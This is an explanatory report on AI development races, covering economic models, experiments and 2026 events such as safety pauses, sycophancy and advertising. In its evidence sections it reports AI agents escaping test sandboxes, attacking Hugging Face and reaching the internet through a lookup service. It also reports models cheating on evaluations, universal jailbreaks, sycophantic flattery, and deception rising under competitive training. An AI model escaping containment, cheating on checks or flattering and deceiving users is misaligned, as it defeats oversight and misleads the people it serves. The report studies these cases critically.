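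The models also differ on whether one careful company makes the race safer. In Polborn's model, one careful player among reckless ones makes no difference. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that if a company can convincingly commit to moving carefully, its competitors should slow down too. A careful company's effect therefore depends on whether its competitors believe it and on what they would gain by overtaking it.

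### When rivals can answer each other

In most of these models, developers choose once and can't react to what the others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the most advanced AI is ahead of that research. A firm can race or "pace" itself so that its AI never gets ahead of safety research.

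Say that a firm developing at full speed adds 20 percent a year to its own profit and takes 15 percent a year off its rival's, and that safety research can keep up with half of full speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by about 5 percent a year. If both pace, profits grow by about 2.5 percent and there is no danger. What happens then depends on how large the yearly risk from racing is:

- Below 2.5 percent, racing is worth the risk to both firms, and they can't sustain a safe pace.
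- Between 2.5 and 10 percent, racing and pacing are both equilibria. The firms prefer to pace, but each will do so only if it expects the other to do the same.
- Above 10 percent, racing all the time is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is. Even against a rival that never slows down, a firm in the lead would gain by pacing for a while. It would give up 10 points of growth a year and avoid a larger risk.

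More danger therefore makes restraint easier. In the situation Tan studied, a worse potential disaster didn't make anyone more careful, because the rival was certain to deploy. Here, a leader that slows down removes the danger until the other firm catches up, and that firm may then slow down too.

However, the firms count only their own profits. They would race at a risk of just under 2.5 percent a year, which means a nearly 40 percent chance of disaster over 20 years. Most people outside the firms would presumably want them to slow down at a much lower risk.

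Secrecy also makes pacing harder in the middle range of risk. If firms keep new models to themselves for six months, one of them could race for that long before its rival noticed, and would gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. The threat of a race afterwards might not deter it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who follow a company's internal models could shorten this delay.

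Both firms in this model are rational, but a real company can't be sure that its rivals are. Fudenberg and Koh examine this uncertainty in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), using a related model in which disaster eventually becomes certain if the firms never stop. If the firms have little trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With an intermediate level of trust, they may either stop at once or race until disaster comes.

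Neither model has more than two firms, but both suggest a reason why the number of developers might matter. If a developer with four rivals is 90 percent sure that each one will show restraint, it can be only about 66 percent sure that all four will (assuming that their reliability is independent). It also has to watch four companies instead of one. This would make restraint harder in a crowded industry even if Polborn is right about the contest itself.

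### Which facts would decide between the models

| | What causes a disaster | What a new developer brings | Effect of more developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Armstrong and colleagues** | The winner's carelessness | One more rival | More risk |
| **Polborn** | The least careful developer | One more rival to beat | Less risk beyond two, if all are equally eager |
| **Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues** | Too little spent on safety | Nothing, since it takes a share of a fixed pool | More risk |
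| **Gan** | Research at any lab | Its own computing power | More risk in the cases he calculated |
| **Fudenberg and Koh** | The most advanced AI getting ahead of safety | (Two firms only) | (Two firms only) |

The answer depends mostly on how much of the danger is common to all developers. If every advanced AI has the same hidden flaw, the most reckless developer will trigger it and the others add little risk, as in Polborn's model. This is plausible for some dangers because leading developers use similar methods. But developers can also make their own mistakes, such as failing to secure a model, and these risks add up. In the earlier example, where five players were about three percentage points safer than two, a separate risk of little more than 1 percent per developer would cancel the difference. Polborn's result therefore holds only if these separate risks are very small, and more developers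 probably mean more risk.

The effect of new developers also depends on whether they bring resources or take them from others. When chips are scarce, a new company may leave each existing company with fewer, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume. If companies published the share of their computing power that goes to safety, researchers could test their prediction by checking whether that share falls as competition grows.

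The number of companies alone is a poor measure of competition. A developer far behind the leaders has little chance of winning and gives them little reason to hurry. One that is close behind and unusually eager may change how all of them behave. A cautious newcomer could even help. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project that put safety before speed could improve the outcome in some circumstances, partly because private firms would become more careful in response.

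### Mergers and monopoly

In these models, a monopolist has no rivals and so no pressure to cut corners to stay ahead, but it can still be too careless. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a monopolist releases a risky AI at the right time for society only if its share of the harm equals its share of the benefit. Suppose a company keeps a quarter of the value its AI creates and its customers get the rest. If a disaster would cost society $1 trillion but the company could lose at most $50 billion, the company would bear at most a twentieth of the harm and would be too willing to release the AI early.

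Competition can also make companies too slow. In Choi and colleagues' model, releasing a technology reveals whether it is safe, and the company can withdraw it if it isn't. When tests before release are unreliable, each of two companies may wait for the other to take the risk of releasing first. A race to the bottom is more likely in the model when being first is more valuable and when the two technologies are more alike. These results apply to failures that a company can survive and correct, not to a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it.

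The case for allowing mergers is therefore weaker than the case against a crowded race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments, but customers would pay more and have less choice. In Gan's scenario, a common rule lowers the risk from 75 percent to about 6 percent without any of the three labs merging.

A national merger might not end the race either. If every American developer merged into one company while a Chinese competitor stayed close behind, two rivals would remain. In Gan's scenario, the risk is much lower with two labs than with three, but in Polborn's model, it is highest with two.

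## Is there evidence that AI developers have cut safety to keep up?

There is some evidence, and it is strongest for developers' written policies. OpenAI's safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival is less careful, and Anthropic gave up a promise to pause training partly because its competitors weren't pausing. People who tested OpenAI's models have also said they got less time than before. But in 2026 each company halted some of its most advanced training to improve security, without waiting for the other to agree.

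### People playing at an AI race

Researchers can't experiment on AI companies, but they can ask volunteers to play a simplified race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an online experiment in which pairs of people acted as companies developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them 1.4 extra points. The game lasted nine rounds on average, and whoever had gone furthest won 100 points. The winner then risked a setback that wiped out all their points. This risk grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

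Suppose a game lasts nine rounds. If both players are always safe, they tie, split the prize and finish with 59 points each. If one player takes a single unsafe step while the other stays safe, that player wins the whole prize. Even in the 90 percent group, one unsafe round in nine carries only a 10 percent risk, so the player can expect about 99 points. If both are always unsafe, they tie again, and each can expect 61 points in the 10 percent group, 27 in the 60 percent group and 7 in the 90 percent group. In the two riskier groups, players would do much better if both stayed safe, but each is tempted to get slightly ahead.

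Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people's general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate gambling task, would affect their choices. Neither prediction held. The researchers added the 10 percent group later.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players copied each other. If two players are level in the race and have both just played safe, one of them might have a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe development next. The researchers estimate that this chance would be about 65 percent if the rival's last move had been unsafe.

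The effect in the study's title is less certain. Being one step ahead lowered the same 50 percent chance to about 43 percent, but the drop was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The estimates show no such effect for players whose own last move was unsafe. Researchers who search for patterns after their predictions fail will sometimes find one by chance, so a new study needs to test this effect with a prediction made in advance.

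Players may also have cut safety for a simpler reason than fear of falling behind. Under the game's rules, only winners risked a setback, so a player too far behind to win could collect 1.4 extra points from each unsafe round at no risk. The weaker teams in Armstrong's model cut safety for much the same reason.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition made people act less safely than they would have alone. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

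### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues reported how seven language models played the same game. People had chosen unsafe development 56 percent of the time in the first five rounds. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17 percent of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33 percent, while three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

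Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development more often when it was last (33 percent) than when it was leading (20 percent). But when the prompt described its company's executive as very willing to take risks, it chose unsafe development more often when it was leading (63 percent) than when it was last (50 percent). Adding players had no consistent effect across models.

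The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues' main test of comprehension used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which wasn't one of the seven models in the study. This smaller model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Pham and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory.

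Neither experiment is strong evidence about how companies behave. An AI developer has investors, customers and lawyers, and its staff argue about risks that nobody can state as a percentage. At most, the experiments show that people in a race sometimes become careless when a rival does, which is a reason to check whether AI developers do the same.

### From months of testing to days

Google's first public chatbot allows a rough comparison of the company's conduct before and after a competitor's release. Google had announced a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but hadn't opened it to the general public as a product when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google announced a chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, and Microsoft presented one for its Bing search engine the next day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know that his company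 had made Google "dance."

Bing's chatbot soon told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. Bloomberg later reported that one Google employee who tried Bard before its launch had called it "a pathological liar" and that some had urged the company not to release it.

Google already had the technology for well over a year, so the arrival of a rival probably explains the timing of its release. But Google also learned from ChatGPT's popularity that the public would put up with a chatbot that made mistakes. That could reasonably make a company more willing to release a product, even if it didn't care about losing its lead.

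The evidence on testing times mostly concerns OpenAI. The company spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In May 2024, it launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week, and that employees received invitations to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

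In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

Automation can make up for lost testing time, but only if it speeds up the work a great deal. Suppose testers are equally likely to discover a particular flaw on any day, and need 60 days on average. They have a 95 percent chance of finding it in six months and an 11 percent chance of finding it in a week. To reach 95 percent in a week, they would have to work about 26 times as fast. Software that runs thousands of standard questions overnight might achieve that for a known type of flaw, but it would help less with a flaw that nobody had thought to look for.

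The timing fits the idea that competition shortened safety testing. OpenAI began to lose its lead in benchmark scores around April 2024, just before its week of testing for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was similar in many ways to a model that OpenAI had already tested and sold, so it may have needed less testing. OpenAI's lead shrank, its methods improved and its new models became more familiar at about the same time, so we can't tell from one company's history how much each of these shortened the testing.

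### Promises that depend on rivals

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Normally, OpenAI doesn't release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a "Critical" model, it also requires safeguards during development.

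To use the clause, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. One argument for such a clause is that a safeguard achieves little if anyone who wants to do harm can use a rival's unprotected model instead. The argument makes more sense for misuse than for accidents, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own model less likely to escape control.

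A clause like this also gives the least careful developer influence over everyone else. If each of the four rivals in the earlier example is careful nine years out of ten, at least one would be careless in about one year out of three, and OpenAI could then consider relaxing its requirements.

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Firstpost quotes Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, as saying that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Anthropic also said that governments had acted more slowly than it expected.

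Kaplan's argument resembles Tan's model, in which holding back protects nobody because a rival will go ahead anyway. Anthropic's statement that competition was a reason for the change is the most direct evidence in the record that competition weakened a safety policy. But blaming competitors is more comfortable than admitting to ambition, so the statement isn't conclusive.

Anthropic could still pause after dropping the promise, and later in the year it did. But a rival that is willing to slow down only if Anthropic does needs to know in advance what Anthropic will do, and a voluntary pause doesn't provide that assurance the way a promise does.

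### Models that companies held back

In April 2026, Anthropic revealed a model called Mythos but did not release it to the public. The company said this was partly because the model was so good at getting around cybersecurity defences that it was too dangerous to release (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic was giving up sales of its most capable product while OpenAI was close behind, which is hard to explain if competition always makes developers put speed ahead of safety.

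The restriction lasted about two months. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that redirected some requests to a less capable model. Customers complained that the company was doing this without telling them, and it changed the practice. The timing of the release is consistent with Anthropic waiting until its safeguards were ready, but also with it waiting only as long as competition allowed. Distinguishing between the two would require knowing what tests the safeguards had to pass and whether Anthropic chose those tests before it chose the release date.

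The American government initiated some of the restrictions. *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, reports that the government directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber capabilities, and that Anthropic later released them again. The government also asked OpenAI to limit a preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, about two weeks after announcing it was working with the government on the risks.

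Testing before the public release of GPT-5.6 found problems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took hours to find "universal jailbreaks", ways to bypass the model's safeguards against cyberattacks in general. OpenAI said it fixed them before the launch. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that the main version of GPT-5.6 cheated more than any other public model it had assessed, and OpenAI released it anyway. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have waited if it had no close rival.

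Developers further behind may take less care. In the same week, SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5, which was some months behind the leading models. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the company may have broken California law by not publishing the required transparency reports. One disputed case is not enough to show that trailing developers are less careful, though Armstrong's model predicts that they would be when everybody can see who is ahead.

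### Stopping after an accident

In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment, and hundreds took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a report in which OpenAI acknowledged missing several warning signs and failing to act on others.

The race may not be to blame for this, since a company with no rivals could have missed the same signs. OpenAI had also deliberately switched off some safeguards for the test, as testers often do to find out what a model can do without restraints. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that running models without cyber safeguards and doing too little adversarial testing may have contributed to some of the year's incidents, but he didn't name a specific case (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust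 them completely'*).

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing well. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August.

The document also gives a rare figure for how much computing power a safety measure uses. OpenAI previously monitored only the work it thought riskiest, but it now monitors all reinforcement learning in which its more capable models use tools. This takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If a developer spends $1 billion running models during training, monitoring them at that rate costs another $200 million. A less careful rival could spend that money on improving its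 models, which is the kind of trade-off that race models assume.

One of OpenAI's pauses came from a rule it had written years earlier. On August 7, it announced that it couldn't rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company therefore paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. This is good evidence that a company's own rules can restrain it during a close race, at least for a few weeks.

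Anthropic also had accidents, in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be closed. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks and stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. The engineers couldn't return to their old jobs until their teams met specified security criteria. Most of the training had resumed by September.

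OpenAI's new controls proved inadequate on September 20, when an agent that wasn't supposed to have internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through a service that looks up web addresses. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the company again stopped training its most advanced models until it had closed the gap and tested the system further. OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again, in a statement quoted in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

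These pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, that competition prevents a developer from stopping while its rivals continue. OpenAI stopped first, although Karpf judged in September that Anthropic was beating it. But each company stopped after an accident that had frightened people, and lawmakers were pressing both to slow down. An accident makes it riskier to carry on, because a second one could bring lawsuits, new laws or the loss of customers. In terms of the battery example, d had risen, so even a firm that cared only about profit might have paused.

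The pauses were also short. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing means giving a company enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than pausing for a fixed period. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) says that market pressure will help determine how long such efforts last. Two weeks was long enough to install new controls but not to make them reliable, as the September escape showed.

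### A delay without an accident

Anthropic's delay in November is a better test because the company said no specific incident had caused it. Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment (making AI behave as people intend).

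News reports differ on what Anthropic had stopped. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a delay in training. The difference affects the cost, because a company that stops releasing finished models loses sales immediately. If it starts training six weeks late instead, it may lose nothing until the model would have come out, and could make up some of the time before then.

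Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The company had gone public less than two weeks earlier, raising $81 billion. The rise is some evidence that a leading developer can slow down without losing its backers. But the shares may have risen for reasons unrelated to safety. Investors may have concluded that the next model would be very powerful, or that the regulation Amodei proposed in the same essay would protect Anthropic's position.

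Six weeks is a meaningful delay in a market where the leading model often changes every few months, but delaying is easier for the leader than for anyone else. If Anthropic also slowed down when it was clearly behind, that would be much stronger evidence that it puts safety before its place in the race.

### Was competition the cause?

Competition alone can't explain all of these decisions. Anthropic faced strong rivals both in February, when it dropped its promise to pause, and in November, when it delayed a model, so something else must have changed in between.

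In his September essay, Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a large group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet's computers. His account fits the timing of the pauses well, but so does Karpf's observation that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares.

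Competition may also raise standards. Amodei says he asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He is describing his own company, and outsiders can't check the second claim without knowing what Anthropic had planned to release and when.

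The explanations predict different things, so better records could separate them.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| **Competition** | Tests get shorter when a rival's launch is near, and longer when the developer is well ahead |
| **Ambition** | The developer hurries just as much when nobody is close behind |
| **A changed view of the risk** | Internal estimates of the danger change before the policy does |
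| **Better methods** | On the same model, the new short tests find as many flaws as the old long ones |

If every developer published when it started and finished testing each model, how many people did the testing, and when it set the launch date, researchers could compare dozens of releases instead of relying on a few employees' accounts. Comparing testing methods would be even easier, because a developer could run its current tests on an old model whose flaws it already knows.

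For now, the best clue to the effect of competition may be the difference between what a developer does alone and what it would accept if its rivals had to do the same. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve future ones. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggests in his November essay that the law should make every leading developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. The two waits may not apply to the same models, but if they are roughly comparable, Anthropic is waiting less than a quarter as long as Amodei thinks the industry should.

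## Does competition make AI products exploit their users or protect them?

AI companies can compete for users by offering a chatbot that gives better advice or one that is merely more pleasant to talk to. People often can't tell from a single conversation which kind they have.

### How approval can teach flattery

Developers usually refine a chatbot with reinforcement learning, which trains it to give more of the kinds of answers that score well. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

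Suppose somebody shows a chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw. An honest answer scores 8 out of 10 for accuracy and 5 for user approval, because people dislike hearing about flaws. A flattering answer scores 5 for accuracy and 9 for approval. If approval makes up 30 percent of the total score, the honest answer wins by 7.1 to 6.2. If approval makes up half, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6.5. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants flattery. A developer that rewarded long conversations would have a similar problem, because the model would learn to do whatever keeps people talking.

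OpenAI seems to have made this kind of mistake in 2025. On April 24 and 25, it rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

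The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reactions. It has since promised to block a launch over behaviour problems even when such trials look good. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

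A monopolist could also train on thumbs-up ratings, so the episode doesn't show that competition was to blame. But a company with close rivals has more reason to care whether people enjoy its product, and in this case their enjoyment was a misleading sign of quality. User feedback also helped OpenAI discover the problem within days. OpenAI might have kept a model that flattered users more mildly if people had liked it and nobody had complained.

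### Training models to win customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for an audience. The models had to sell products, campaign for election candidates and post about the news. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then played 20 people with different biographies, who chose the message they preferred and explained why. The researchers trained the model on the more popular message and, in one version of the method, on the audience's comments too.

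They then had each trained model compete against its original version and asked GPT-4o, a larger model, to look for false or misleading claims. The table gives the results for the version that used comments. A model that had learned nothing would win 50 percent of the time.

| Task and model | Contests won after training | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales, Qwen** | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
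| **Sales, Llama** | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| **Elections, Qwen** | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| **Elections, Llama** | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| **Social media, Qwen** | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| **Social media, Llama** | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models had instructions to stay truthful, but deception rose in five of the six cases. In one sales pitch, a trained model said a watch case was made of silicone, which wasn't in the product description. In a post about a bombing, another gave the death toll as 80 instead of 78.

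El and Zou's most striking figure is a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of posts, or from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. It is a real change, though most posts were still accurate. The evidence on sales is much weaker. GPT-4o checked Llama's sales pitches three times and twice found exactly as much misrepresentation before training as after. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so deception evidently isn't necessary for success.

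The results also depended on how the audience was simulated. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar traits instead of giving them biographies, the trained models still won more often. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language in elections rose again, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly.

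In a separate test, real people chose the sales pitches Llama wrote after training over its earlier ones in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 percent). This shows that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but not that people would believe the false ones. The simulated customers never received the product, so they couldn't return a watch case made of the wrong material or warn their friends about the seller. El and Zou suggest that real users might punish fabrication because they can draw on outside knowledge.

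The experiment is therefore a good model of customers who never find out that a seller has misled them. It is weaker evidence about the effects of competition itself, since a seller with no competitors could train its model the same way.

### Advertising inside the conversation

A chatbot that carries ads serves advertisers as well as users, and the two groups may want different things. OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 and has expanded them quickly. In late August, they were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports 20,000 advertisers at that time. By October 21, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service and it was available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

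When OpenAI announced a test of ads in ChatGPT, it promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads would not influence the chatbot's answers and that the company would not optimize for the time people spend in the app. The ads would be labeled and appear below answers, on the free tier and on Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month in the United States. They would not appear near topics such as health or politics, or in accounts where OpenAI thinks the user is under 18. People on the free tier can opt out of ads if they accept fewer messages a day.

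Other companies are being similarly careful. Google puts ads in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, and Microsoft shows them in parts of Copilot. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that clearly labelled ads were the common pattern in companies' official documents as of May 2026.

Competition may be one reason for the caution. PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, reports that OpenAI declared a "code red" in December 2025 and postponed its advertising plans to focus on improving ChatGPT. Google's Gemini was gaining users quickly at the time, so OpenAI had good reason to worry about quality. But the delay lasted only about two months.

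For now, OpenAI also has a financial reason to be cautious. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, so $1 billion a year in ad revenue is less than a dollar per user, while one American Go subscriber pays $96 a year. Slanting answers to sell more ads would make little financial sense if it drove away even one subscriber for every hundred users. It would make more sense if ads earned $20 per user.

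In March, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that people rarely dismissed the ads. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because people wouldn't lose trust over an influence they hadn't noticed.

Experiments show that such an influence could be hard to notice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), researchers had chatbots recommend books, some of them sponsored. Chatbots instructed to persuade were 96 percentage points more likely to use superlatives and emotional language about sponsored books than about the others. They were also 55 points more likely to attach caveats or warnings to the unsponsored books. Outright invention was rare, at 3 points. With sponsored placement but no instruction to persuade, the chatbots' descriptions showed almost no slant.

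This supports OpenAI's decision to keep ads separate from answers, but it also shows that a company could end that separation with a small change. Someone who reads a mild warning about a book can't tell whether a competing publisher paid for it.

Chatbots often comply with much gentler requests from the company that runs them. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites a test in which most of 23 leading models, after only a soft nudge, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The paper itself found that users can protect themselves with a short request. The best one cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero for two OpenAI models. But people won't make such a request unless they suspect a problem. As with the hotel's hidden fee, those who know what to ask could get a cheap service that everyone else pays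 for.

In companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner, it is harder to separate the commercial motive from the conversation. An ad can sit below an answer about flights, but users keep subscribing to a companion app because they are attached to it. An app that encouraged users to see their friends more often might lose business to one that told users how much it had missed them, and some users would sincerely say they preferred the second app. General chatbots face a milder version of this problem. OpenAI listed emotional over-reliance among the risks of its sycophantic update, and said that many more people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

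### When rivals make a product safer

By contrast, sellers have a reason to protect users when an unsafe product costs them money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI developer that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its model to answer customers' questions. If an agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency may lose its reputation or pay a fine. The developer can reduce such accidents for all the agencies by training the model further, and each agency can also pay for extra training that helps only itself.

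An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, and some of its new customers come from its rivals. The agency counts the whole gain, but for the industry part of it is just a transfer. In Tsoy's formulas, a cut in one firm's accident costs is worth more to that firm than to the industry by a factor of

$$\frac{2+\gamma(m-2)}{2-\gamma}$$

where m is the number of firms and γ measures how alike their products are, from 0 to 1. With five firms and γ = 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. For every dollar of profit that the safer firm gains, its rivals lose about 57 cents. Competing firms therefore spend more on safety than they would if they all agreed to maximize their joint profit.

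The same formulas show how much each firm would invest. The table assumes that doubling the training data halves the accidents that training can prevent, and that the developer does little of the training itself. It uses a scale on which 100 is the investment that would maximize the profit of a two-firm industry.

| Safety investment per firm | Two firms | Five firms |
|---|---|---|
| **Best for the industry's profit** | 100 | 63 |
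| **What competing firms choose** | 115 | 95 |
| **Best for profits and customers' gains from trade together** | 132 | 99 |

In both columns, competition pushes investment above the level the industry would prefer. But each firm invests less when there are five than when there are two, because it sells less and so gains less from avoiding accidents. Tsoy's result therefore compares the choices of competing firms with those of a cartel, and doesn't mean that every additional competitor makes products safer.

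In this example, firms also invest somewhat less than would be best once customers' gains are included, though the gap is small with five firms. Many firms selling very similar products would invest more than that. The last row leaves out any direct harm that accidents do to customers.

The developer has a different problem, which is that it pays for all of the safety training but collects only part of the savings. Suppose another $1 million of training would save five agencies $300,000 each, or $1.5 million in total. The developer has to pay for the training before it negotiates fees, and can then raise each agency's fee by only half of what that agency saves. It would collect $750,000, which is $250,000 less than the training costs, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would all gain by paying for it together, but each one negotiates separately.

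In Tsoy's model, adding more developers lowers the fees that agencies pay but doesn't change safety investment, assuming that switching between developers takes some effort. The pressure for safety there comes from firms competing for the final customers.

The model covers errors such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, but excludes catastrophic risks. In its basic version, the firms bear the losses from accidents themselves, through fines or damaged reputation. No travel agency could pay for a disaster that harmed millions of people, so its own losses would be a poor guide to how much it should spend on preventing one.

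### Do business customers pay for reliability?

Tsoy's mechanism works only if customers care enough about safety to switch suppliers. Businesses are the most likely to do so, because they can test a product before buying it and may lose a great deal if it fails.

The evidence that businesses pay extra for reliability and security is indirect. Demirer and colleagues found that most use on OpenRouter goes to closed models, although open models with similar test scores are much cheaper. Some buyers may be paying for reliability or better data protection, but brand loyalty could also explain the choice. A better test would compare what businesses pay for two versions of the same model that differ only in their security guarantees.

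Even a careful business has less influence over its AI supplier once it has committed to that supplier's model. Fideres, an economic consultancy, warns that a company's workflows, custom tools and staff training can tie it to one model. If switching suppliers would cost a company $2 million, its current supplier could let security slip enough to cost the company $1 million and still keep the contract. But AI may make switching cheaper if it becomes good at converting one supplier's tools to work with another's.

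### Are AI companies pricing below cost?

An AI company may also treat its users well now in order to exploit them later. Fideres reported in mid-2026 that no developer of large language models was yet profitable on a standalone basis. It described the industry's spending as a bet that today's losses will lead to high profits later.

A company can sell at a loss without engaging in predatory pricing. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson*, American law has required proof that the price was below an appropriate measure of the seller's costs, often the costs that rise with each extra sale, and that the seller had a realistic prospect of recovering its losses once competition weakened. European law on predatory pricing applies mainly to companies that are already dominant, and doesn't always require proof that they could recover their losses.

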